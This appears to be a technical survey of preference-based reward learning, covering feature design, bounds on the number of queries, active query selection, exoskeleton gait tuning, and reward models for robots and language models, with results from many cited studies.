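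The designer still has to choose what the network receives as input. With only the distance to the other car, the network can't distinguish a car in front from one behind. Adding an input for this distinction revealed that one participant preferred to be in front. The original network also receives input from only one moment at a time, so it can't measure a change in speed. It therefore couldn't learn the preferences of the passenger who cares about braking, however many questions they answered.

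### Teaching one feature at a time

If a person knows which feature the robot is missing, they can teach it that feature directly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) introduces the feature trace, a movement from a state where a feature is high to one where it is low. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance is comfortable. They repeat this from different heights and in different directions.

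Every pair of states in a trace provides a comparison, because the feature should have a higher value in the earlier state. A neural network learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, with the feature's value in place of the reward. Training also pushes all the starting points towards one value and all the end points towards another. A trace with 31 states, the average in one set of experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650 comparisons. The person has to make only ten movements to produce them, though the comparisons are far from independent.

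Four traces from an expert teacher were enough to learn simple features, such as height above the table. More complicated features needed more, and after ten traces the network had learned only the general shape of a feature for staying away from two objects and the space between them. Training on both positions and orientations also caused problems because the two were correlated in the data. Bobu and colleagues therefore used one or the other, which again required the designer to know which inputs mattered.

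Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer to the true ones than an untrained network was, and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964). Because of the pandemic, they had to move a simulated arm with a mouse, and several complained about this.

The quality of the features mattered more when the robot had to learn several of them. With one feature missing and two already known, even novices' features led to a more accurate reward than a neural network trained on expert demonstrations. When the robot started with no features, the expert's traces still gave an advantage on the more complex tasks, but the novices' did not. Small errors in several features can add up. The comparison also favoured the network, because its demonstrations came from an expert on a real robot.

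In the full system, when a correction leads to a low β̂, the robot asks for traces of the missing feature, adds that feature to the list and then learns from the original correction. But the experimenters told the novices which features to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. Bobu and colleagues also note that people might not know how to demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort.

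### Asking a language model for the list

A language model can suggest features before anyone has answered a question. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) built a system called OPEN that does this to recommend news articles. From a short description of the task, GPT-4 proposes ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. The ranking sets the prior, which allows a wider range of weights for higher-ranked features.

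The rest of the method follows the usual loop. Each option in a query has two of the ten features, which gives 45 possible options and 990 pairs of different options, few enough for the system to score every possible question by information gain. GPT-4 turns the chosen pair into a question with example articles, the person answers, and the system updates its belief about the weights. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 first judges which features each article has, and the linear model then predicts the choice from those features.

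About 40 people tried each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then picking one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's predictions improved more and sooner than those of a system in which GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. Even when both had the same questions and answers, the linear model predicted better than GPT-4. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this gap may have closed.

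Two other results depend less on the particular model. The system learned much less from participants when they read raw lists of features instead of ordinary sentences. Participants' own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices less well than the learned weights did. People can apparently recognise what they like without being able to say how much each feature matters.

OPEN removes the work of writing features by hand, but it uses the same ten throughout the conversation. If GPT-4 leaves out something important, the linear model still has no weight for it. News articles are an easy case because a language model can read an article and judge its topic. A driving feature has to be a number computed from a trajectory, so a person or a code-writing model still has to turn "brakes gently" into a formula.

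Later systems use language models in other ways. According to Merker and colleagues, MAPLE, published in 2025, uses them to select queries and make answering easier. Merker and colleagues' own method uses a language model to remove features from the list.

### Sorting the features before asking

Merker and colleagues start with ten demonstrations and sort the candidate features into three groups: well taught, underspecified (neglected by the person) and irrelevant. They identify the underspecified features with an earlier method of theirs, based on how much the features vary across the demonstrations. To identify the irrelevant features, they ask GPT-5.2 about each feature ten times and take the majority answer.

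They then draw samples from the belief that the demonstrations produced and fit a normal distribution to them. From this they build a new prior, changing each group of features separately:

| Group | Centre of the new prior | Certainty of the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Same as after the demonstrations | Same as after the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Zero | None (flat) |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Typical certainty of a well-taught feature × share of "irrelevant" votes |

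Merker and colleagues tested this in two simulated scenes, in which an arm carried a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, such as the distance to an apple. They made each relevant feature underspecified on its own, then each pair, which gave 20 cases across the two scenes. They measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that ranked highest under the learned weights.

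On average, the new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the utensil scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and where the utensil pointed. Removing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about features that do matter. But if the method wrongly labels a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards good evidence, and the person has to supply it again.

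The explanations, which name the underspecified features and ask the person to focus on them, helped at first in simulation. But when only one feature was underspecified, performance later declined. The answers kept increasing the weight on that feature, and because the weight vector w can't be longer than one, the other weights shrank. None of these answers indicated how to balance the feature against the rest.

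Twelve people tried all four combinations of prior (old or new) and explanation (with or without). They learned what the robot was supposed to do with the coffee cup, watched three good examples, and answered ten queries for each of two tasks. Together, the new prior and the explanation improved the learned reward by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

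However, participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions. Some liked knowing what to focus on, but one enjoyed balancing the features, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot named.

The study tested the questions and explanations, but not the sorting. Merker and colleagues gave the system the correct groups, and the flawed demonstrations came from a simulated person. Participants also worked towards goals the researchers had set. In a separate demonstration, a real arm carried a knife past a cat. After training that had neglected the cat, ten standard queries produced paths that went much closer to it than the paths from the new prior. Both versions already had a feature for the distance to the cat, and neither could have created one.

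### When a network finds the wrong reason

If a reward network receives the whole state, nobody has to list the features. But the network can use any pattern that predicts the answers, including one that has nothing to do with why people gave them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion, a form of causal confusion.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how serious this can be under favourable conditions. They gave networks all the information needed to work out the true reward and trained them on 52,326 comparisons per task, with answers computed from that reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

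| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training data. Moving it forwards brought it closer to the mouth, so the network learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness. A robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and sometimes behind it. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 277, compared with 124 for the robot trained on the true reward, so the optimiser had not failed.

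A designer who writes "distance from the spoon to the mouth" rules out this mistake, because the formula treats a spoon behind the mouth like one in front of it. The linear model can still make the same kind of error if its designer leaves the real reason for a choice off the list, as with the braking passenger. A network can learn the wrong reason even when the real one is available in its inputs. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles greatly improved the robot's behaviour.

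The networks predicted new comparisons accurately despite the problem, because those comparisons contained the same coincidences as the training data. Tien and colleagues found that accuracy was only weakly related to the robot's success, and that some networks with over 99% accuracy still produced bad behaviour. They recommend more varied data and further questions during learning. For example, adding one comparison with the spoon behind the patient's head would be more useful than adding many more with the spoon in front.

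Such a comparison has to include bad behaviour, which a safety filter on a real robot would block. Merker and colleagues therefore showed their participants simulated clips. They explain that a reward trained only on clips of acceptable behaviour tends to overrate the behaviour that people reject.

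## How the cost grows with the number of features

A designer who worries about leaving out a feature can add more features, but each one adds a weight, which requires more answers from the person and more computation.

### A floor on the number of answers

Counting the possible answers explains part of this cost. Each answer is either "A" or "B", so there are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of n answers. The system's final estimate depends on the answers, so it can reach at most 2ⁿ different estimates, even if it adapts each question to the previous answers.

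Suppose the estimate must lie within an angle θ of the true weights, whatever those are. The directions within θ of one estimate form a cap on the sphere of all directions. In d dimensions, a cap covers at most ½(sin θ)^(d−1) of the sphere. The caps around all the estimates must cover the whole sphere between them, so 2ⁿ × ½(sin θ)^(d−1) has to be at least 1. Rearranging gives

n ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/sin θ) + 1.

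| Number of features | Within 18.2° (alignment 0.95) | Within 10° (alignment 0.985) | Within 5° (alignment 0.996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 33 | 49 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 1,679 | 2,524 | 3,518 |

At an angle of 10°, each extra feature requires about 2.5 more answers. Halving a small angle requires about one more answer per feature. Requiring the system to succeed for only half of all possible weights saves only one answer.

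Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, prove a similar limit for the kind of model that Nadagouda and colleagues use, where the person is a point in space. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one, the average squared error after i answers is at least

d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe),

however the system chooses its questions. The square root of this limit halves with every d answers, which matches the result for angles.

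In practice, people answer many more questions than this. The floor for 20 features is 49 answers, but Biyik and colleagues judged that 70 were needed for just four driving features. They aimed for sensible driving, while the floor is for reaching a particular angle, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. We should still expect a gap, because the floor assumes that every question halves the remaining possibilities and that nobody makes a mistake.

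### What mistakes add

If a person picks the wrong option 10% of the time on every question, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits of information. The lower bound on the number of questions for 20 features then rises from 49 to about 92. At a 20% error rate, it rises to about 176.

In the logistic model, answers also become less informative as the system learns. Suppose only two candidates for w are left, and drive A's reward is 0.5 higher than drive B's under one and 0.5 lower under the other. The probability of answer A is then 62% under the first and 38% under the second, so the answer provides just 0.044 bits about which candidate is right. If the reward differences are 0.25 instead, it provides 0.011 bits, about a quarter as much. Halving the error therefore takes roughly four times as many answers, instead of one more answer per feature. Two drives with a larger feature difference would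 make the question easier, but physically possible drives can differ only so much.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee with the same pattern. They assume a linear reward, the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed set of n comparisons. Their estimate ŵ is the weight vector that makes the observed answers most probable. If the comparisons cover every direction, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

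√( (1/n) Σ [(ŵ − w)·ψᵢ]² ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ),

where ψᵢ is the feature difference of query i and C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two options. Apart from the confidence term log(1/δ), the right side grows with √(d/n). Twice as many features need about twice as many answers, and half the error needs four times as many. A matching lower bound shows that no other estimator can improve on this rate in general.

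The number γ accounts for how predictable the answers can be. It is 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L and B are the greatest possible lengths of a feature vector and of w. Raising LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of answers in the guarantee by about 870. A real system would need a much smaller increase, because the proof treats every answer as if it were as predictable as the most predictable one. The growth with d and n is more informative than the constants.

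### When structure lowers the cost

The floor applies when the weights could point in any direction. Knowing the sign of every weight in advance, as Katz and colleagues did for their driving features, lowers the floor by one answer per feature. For 20 features and an angle of 10°, it falls from 49 answers to 29.

A larger saving is possible if most of the weights are zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, give the example of someone choosing a phone mainly by price, camera and interface, although phones differ in many other ways. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the best achievable squared error falls from the order of d/n to the order of

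(k/n) · log(d/k).

With ten relevant features out of 1,000, d is 1,000 but k·log(d/k) is only 46, so the system needs about a twentieth as many answers, leaving constants aside. The number of bits needed also falls. It takes about 78 bits to identify the ten relevant features and at least 24 more to fix a direction among them to within 10°, for a total of about 100 bits instead of 2,524.

The estimator with the best rate has to fit the weights separately for every possible set of k features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000. Yao and colleagues therefore also analyse a practical alternative, which pushes many weights to zero by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Its squared error is of the order of k·log(d)/n if the features vary independently enough in the comparisons. Without that condition, the guarantee is only of the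 order of √(k·log(d)/n). In experiments on artificial data and on comparisons of language model answers, methods that exploited sparsity needed less data and predicted preferences better.

The lower bound that Yao and colleagues prove depends on how many independent directions the feature differences span, not on the number of features d, so redundant features don't raise it. If a designer accidentally includes speed in both miles and kilometres per hour, for example, the second copy adds a weight but no new direction. Preference data can't separate the two weights, but planning doesn't require separate values as long as the two features always move together.

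### How much good questions can save

When answers are always correct, choosing questions adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, study the same kind of model as Canal and colleagues, which represents the person as an unknown point in a ball of radius R. Each comparison indicates which side of a flat boundary the point is on. A query about reward weights likewise divides the space of possible w along the boundary w·ψ = 0.

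If the system fixes all its questions in advance, it needs at least

(2/e) · (R/ε) · d

of them to guarantee an error below ε. In four dimensions, that is 29 questions for an error of a tenth of the radius and 294 for a hundredth. Most of the boundaries end up far from the person's point, where they don't help to refine the estimate.

The adaptive method works in stages. It asks a set of questions, moves the centre of the search to its new estimate, halves the search radius and repeats. A hundredth of the radius takes seven stages, compared with four for a tenth. The number of questions needed grows roughly as d·log(d)·log(R/ε), so ten times the precision no longer costs ten times as many questions. (The constant in the proof is in the hundreds, so the formula is useful for comparing growth rates but not for planning a study.)

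Massimino and Davenport note that the method can be extended to noisy answers. But each stage compares items that are closer together, which people find hardest to tell apart. Under the logistic model with a limited feature difference, the information from even the best question shrinks in proportion to the square of the remaining error. Active selection can still eliminate a large share of the questions, but beyond some level of precision it no longer has an exponential advantage.

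Choosing questions well also prevents gaps in what they cover. The guarantee from Zhu and colleagues limits the error on feature differences like those in the data. If the two drives in every query have the same distance to other cars, the weight on distance can be completely wrong without affecting the left side of the formula. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options where choosing the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the system has, because an option that few comparisons cover can look good by chance. If the system instead subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each option's estimated reward, the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

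For a system that can choose its questions, they suggest picking the feature difference that past queries cover worst, meaning the ψ with the largest value of

√(ψᵀ Σ⁻¹ ψ),

where Σ is the average of ψψᵀ over those queries. Suppose that 90 of the first 100 queries had ψ = (1, 0), a difference in speed, and ten had ψ = (0, 1), a difference in distance. Another speed query would score 1.05 and another distance query 3.16, so the system asks about distance. This rule is cheap because it ignores the answers, but for the same reason it can keep asking about a weight that previous answers have already shown to be irrelevant to the robot's decision.

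### What the computer has to do

More features also make each question slower to choose. The work of scoring the query pool by information gain grows the most slowly, because it is only proportional to the number of features. The two billion operations for four features become ten billion with 20. Canal and colleagues point out that the mean squared error after each possible answer is closer to what the designer wants to minimise, but predicting it would take far more computation because it requires new samples for every candidate pair.

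The sampler slows down much more. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Half of the unit ball's volume is more than 0.97 from the center with 20 features, and more than 0.999 with 1,000. From a point on the surface, a random step of length 0.5 lands inside the ball about 34% of the time with four features, 14% with 20 and practically never with 1,000. A simple Metropolis sampler rejects steps that land outside, so to keep a reasonable share of them it has to shorten its steps in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. Because the steps go in random directions, the number needed to cross the ball then grows roughly in proportion to d.

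Each step requires computing w·ψ for all n answers, which takes n·d operations. A system that goes from 4 features to 20 and collects five times as many answers therefore does roughly 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as much work per update. Samplers that follow the slope of the posterior can take longer steps and avoid part of this increase.

The number of samples matters too. A thousand samples vary around their average in at most 999 directions. With 1,000 features, the samples don't vary at all in at least one direction, so the system treats its uncertainty there as zero and doesn't choose questions to reduce it.

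A fixed query pool also becomes sparse as the number of features grows. If the feature differences in a pool of 500,000 pairs point in random directions, the closest one to an ideal question is typically about 1° away with four features, 33° with 20 and 81° with 1,000. At 81°, the two are nearly at right angles, so the stored question can resolve only a small part of the uncertainty that the ideal one would address. Enlarging the pool is impractical because the number of pairs needed to get within a given angle grows exponentially with the number of features. Researchers with many features therefore have to construct new questions or accept less suitable ones from the pool.

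### Eight outcomes in simulation

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, by Park and Collins at Stanford University, measures how several of these costs combine. In this study of assistive devices such as exoskeletons, the features are outcomes for the wearer, such as energy use. The system can't compute these outcomes from the device's settings because every body responds differently, so each query requires trying a new setting, measuring the outcomes and asking whether the wearer prefers the new setting to the previous one. The researchers allow two minutes per query.

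They simulated 30 users, each with eight control settings, eight outcomes and a randomly drawn nonlinear reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The system represented the reward with a Gaussian process. It was tested on predicting which of two new outcomes the user would prefer, with easy and difficult pairs weighted equally.

| How the system chose queries | Queries to reach 10% error | Time at two minutes each |
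|---|---|---|
| At random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Park and Collins propose boundary lookahead, which picks 32 settings whose comparison with the current one is still uncertain. For each candidate query, it estimates how much the result would reduce the average uncertainty about those 32 comparisons, counting what the system would learn about both the reward and the outcomes. Choosing a query took 1.15 seconds on a single processor thread, compared with 0.78 for information gain, so neither method would delay a physical trial.

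The required precision affected the number of queries more than the selection method did. When the test included only pairs with a reward gap of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead reached 10% error after about 50 queries. Pairs with smaller gaps are hard even for the simulated users, who chose the worse option 24% of the time at a gap of 0.02 and 8% at 0.04. For many devices, a setting within 0.08 of the best might be good enough, and under two hours of testing is much more realistic than 14.

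Information gain saved queries when there were few outcomes, but it became less useful as the number grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more queries than random selection did. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout. Park and Collins suggest that information gain tends to choose queries in remote regions, where the system has little data and its sampled rewards differ only because each extrapolates differently. An answer there resolves the difference in that region without improving predictions elsewhere. Remote regions make up more of a space as the number of dimensions grows. In a square with sides of length one, 36% of the area is within 0.1 of an edge, while in an eight-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, 83% of the volume is that close to a face.

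This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the number of control settings rose along with the number of outcomes. That made it harder for the system to predict what each setting would do. Information gain doesn't account for that uncertainty, and the person may end up answering a different question from the one selected. Choosing questions by information gain also led to less accurate predictions of the outcomes than choosing them at random. Neither problem would arise in the driving task, where a simulator computes the features exactly. A linear reward should also suffer less from remote questions, because the same weights apply everywhere. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using information gain for flexible rewards with unknown outcomes than for a linear reward with the same number of features.

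In these simulations, a linear model's error levelled off above 10%, even with boundary lookahead, while the Gaussian process continued to improve. Some shortfall was inevitable because Park and Collins had drawn the true rewards from a nonlinear family. How often a linear model would fall short with people depends on how nonlinear their preferences are.

The researchers also tested incorrect lists of features, this time with ten outcomes. Leaving out outcomes that mattered sharply increased the error, while adding irrelevant ones increased it only modestly. This fits the theory, in which an extra feature requires some additional answers, but more answers can't make up for a missing feature, as with the braking passenger. Park and Collins recommend keeping any moderately plausible feature, but not adding measurements indiscriminately.

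With more noise, every method needed more queries, but the relative advantage of active selection grew. This is consistent with the theoretical result that noise limits what good questions can achieve, because that result concerns very high precision. At 10% error, a system still benefits from avoiding questions whose answers would be mostly noise.

The method has not yet been tested on people, and the simulation was favourable in some respects. The system selected queries using the true noise level of the users' judgements, and its reward model made the same smoothness assumptions that were used to generate the users. The second advantage seems minor, since error after 1,000 queries was between 6.4% and 7.7% for all four families of simulated users, three of which didn't match the model. Fatigue is a bigger concern, because no simulated user got tired or lost interest during 14 hours of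 comparisons. Some of the query counts for individual users are also extrapolated from a fitted curve, because those users' error was still above 10% after 1,000 queries. This probably affects the comparison at the highest number of outcomes most.

### Tuning an exoskeleton with real people

Studies with people have used far fewer questions, partly because they had an easier goal. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) introduced CoSpar, which searches for the most comfortable gait for a person wearing Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton. CoSpar needs to find one good gait rather than predict every preference.

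CoSpar divides each gait setting into discrete values and keeps a Gaussian process belief about every combination. With ten values per setting, two settings give 100 combinations and six give a million. The covariance matrix for a million combinations would have a trillion entries. In timing tests, CoSpar was inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this with LineCoSpar, which searches along one line at a time. In each round, it goes through the following steps:

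1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait that currently looks best.
2. Update the belief only for points on that line and for gaits with earlier feedback.
3. Draw one plausible reward function from the belief and try the gait that it ranks highest.
4. Ask the person to compare this gait with the previous one. They can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

With ten points on each line, the belief covers at most 68 gaits in round 30, however many settings there are. This saves computation, but the system still needs the user's answers, because a random line may miss the direction in which the gait needs to improve. In simulations with six settings and error-free answers, the system was trying highly rated gaits after about 20 rounds if the user also suggested changes, and it improved more slowly without suggestions.

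Six able-bodied people then used it to tune step length, step duration, step width, step height and two pelvis angles. Each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. A suggestion can provide more information than a comparison, because naming one of six settings and a direction gives up to 3.6 bits, even before the person says how large the change should be.

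After the learning phase, each participant compared the gait that the system rated best with four random ones, without being told that learning had ended. Four people preferred the system's choice every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once, for a total of 20 out of 24 comparisons. This suggests that an hour is enough to find a gait that most people prefer to a random one. But a random gait is easy to improve on, and no participant used a version that chose its questions at random, so the study doesn't show how much LineCoSpar's selection helped.

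Pooling answers from several people would be another way to reduce the burden on each one. Tucker and colleagues tested this indirectly by fitting a formula with four weights to the preferences of five participants and predicting those of the sixth, leaving out each participant in turn. The formula correctly predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the preferences of five people, but only 12.5% of the other person's, which is worse than guessing. That person preferred gaits that kept the body's weight over the supporting foot, and a different feature, a simple measure of this, predicted all of their choices. Tucker and colleagues also expect people with paraplegia, who are among the exoskeleton's intended users, to have different preferences from the able-bodied volunteers.

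## Reward networks trained on many comparisons

A reward network computes the reward directly from the state of a robot, the screen of a video game or the text of an answer. But even a small network has thousands of parameters instead of four weights. This changes how a system chooses questions, learns from the answers and goes wrong.

### Training the reward and the agent together

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, three processes run at the same time:

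1. An agent acts in a simulator. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy, the network that chooses its actions, to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows a person two at a time. The person picks one, calls it a tie or says they can't tell. The system discards pairs that the person can't judge.
3. The reward network trains on the answers so far, and its updated predictions go back to the agent.

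The choice model is the usual logistic one, where the reward of a clip is the sum of the network's outputs over the clip's time steps. The training loss is the sum of −log P(answer) over all the answers. Minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation, which looks for the one set of parameters that makes the answers most probable, whereas the Bayesian method keeps a distribution over many sets.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so no answer has a probability below 5%. Suppose the network's reward for A is ten units higher than for B, but the person picks B by mistake. That answer adds 10 to the loss under the plain logistic model but only 3 under this assumption. With the larger loss, training may distort the reward to fit the mistake.

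For the robot tasks, the reward network had two layers of 64 units. With 20 inputs, that makes about 5,600 parameters, while 700 answers contain at most 700 bits. Many different networks can therefore fit the same answers, including some that just memorise them. To prevent memorisation, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers and penalised large parameters, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

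The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so the reward network needs comparisons of the new behaviour. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. A linear reward depends less on comparisons of new behaviour, because the same few weights apply to every trajectory.

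### Asking where the networks disagree

Christiano and colleagues wanted to choose informative questions, but computing a posterior over thousands of parameters was impractical, so they trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on its own random resample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see and kept those for which the three networks' predictions varied most.

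Suppose three networks give clip A chances of winning of 90%, 50% and 10%, which have a variance of 0.11. For two identical clips, all three networks predict 50% and the variance is zero, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal. If we treat the networks as three equally likely rewards, the first query has an information gain of 0.35 bits and the second has none. Ensemble disagreement is a rough substitute for information gain that uses three samples instead of a thousand.

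To test the rule, the researchers replaced it with random selection on the robot tasks and the Atari games, using answers computed from the true reward. They report that choosing by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and they call the rule a crude approximation. This may be because three networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake, or can disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with the task.

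### What 700 and 5,500 answers achieved

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game, the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Atari agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer computed answers. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

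People took three to five seconds to answer each question, and a whole task took 30 minutes to five hours of their time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reducing the number of questions further would therefore have saved little money.

These raters also worked from instructions. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were to look first at how far the robot's centre moved to the right, then at its height. In effect, the designers described two features in words, and the raters computed them by eye. The raters were also asked to judge only what happened in the clip. This pushes people towards comparing total reward, so the experiment is weak evidence that they would naturally judge clips that way.

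The method is more useful for behaviour that has no existing reward formula. The researchers used 900 answers, given in less than an hour, to teach the hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time.

### PEBBLE and B-Pref

An untrained agent moves mostly at random, so its first clips give a person little to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lets the agent explore before anyone compares clips. During this phase, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and a nearby state from its past, which encourages it to try new things.

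PEBBLE's second change was to reuse old experience. Each time the reward network changes, the rewards stored with the agent's past actions become outdated. PEBBLE recomputes all of them, so the agent can keep learning from everything it has done. With 1,400 computed answers, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward on three simulated walking and running tasks. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward with either 1,400 or 2,100 answers.

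Lee and colleagues then answered questions themselves. They taught a hopping robot to do a backflip with 50 answers and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also used 200 answers to teach an agent to walk on both legs, after it had earned a top score from a hand-written walking reward by walking on one. No behaviour took more than an hour of their time. But they had designed the system and knew exactly what they wanted, so other users may need to answer more questions.

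Most of these tests used answers without mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with less reliable simulated teachers. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, another answers according to the logistic model, and a third gives more weight to the end of each clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip shows good behaviour, or call similar clips equal. Both PEBBLE and the older method did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the first two teachers, which sometimes gave wrong answers.

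The benchmark also compared several ways of choosing which pairs to ask about. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs that the networks were uncertain about worked better than choosing at random. Choosing pairs to cover the range of behaviour was no better than random and took longer. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing by uncertainty gave no extra benefit on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks, so the benefit of this method depends on the task.

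One of the rules that worked on the four-legged robot picks the pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. In theory it has the same flaw as volume removal, because two identical clips would get the highest score. The teacher called more of these pairs equal, but the agent learned more from them. The rule only chooses among clips of the agent's own varied behaviour, which probably keeps completely useless pairs rare.

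### Turning a language model into a reward model

The B-Pref paper notes that by 2021 researchers had also used preference-based learning to train GPT-3 to summarise text. Language models have since become the largest application of preference-based learning, and the reward network is now usually a language model itself.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to turn a language model into a reward network. The last layer of a language model normally predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer replaces it with a layer that computes a single number from the model's internal representation of the final token. The developer then trains the network on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the same logistic loss as before.

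That internal representation is a list of thousands of numbers, and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. This has the same form as the linear reward, except that the network computes the features and training usually changes them along with the weights. Developers use the finished reward model to train another language model by reinforcement learning. They can also use it for best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

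### Present scale

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists training sets of 80,000 to more than 2.4 million pairs for several widely used reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on the 26 million that passed their checks. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, most of which measure how often a model gives the better answer a higher reward.

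| Reward model | Parameters | Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8 billion | 80,000 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70 billion | 80,000 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 26 million | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 26 million | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 26 million | 85.8 |

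With the new data, a model with 1.7 billion parameters did better on average than one with 70 billion. But the amount of data alone doesn't explain this. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting set, the model didn't improve. With checked data, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model.

People labelled a trusted set of pairs to check the data. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. In one test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points, while those following the full procedure raised it by 3.2. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1.

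The system also chose which further pairs to label, using a much simpler rule than information gain. It used the reward model's past mistakes, instead of a posterior, to find where the model was weak. It tested the current model on each trusted pair, then retrieved similar unchecked pairs: up to eight if the model was wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence, and only one if it was right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide.

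*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest average across six scores, at 76.9, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68.5. The comparison leaves out the stronger Llama-based version, which averages 84.0 on the same six scores in Liu and colleagues' results. The general-purpose models compared date from 2024, so Skywork's lead doesn't show that a dedicated reward model would beat a current general-purpose model.

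A reward model's average benchmark score is also an uncertain guide to its usefulness. Liu and colleagues found that raising the score on RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks.

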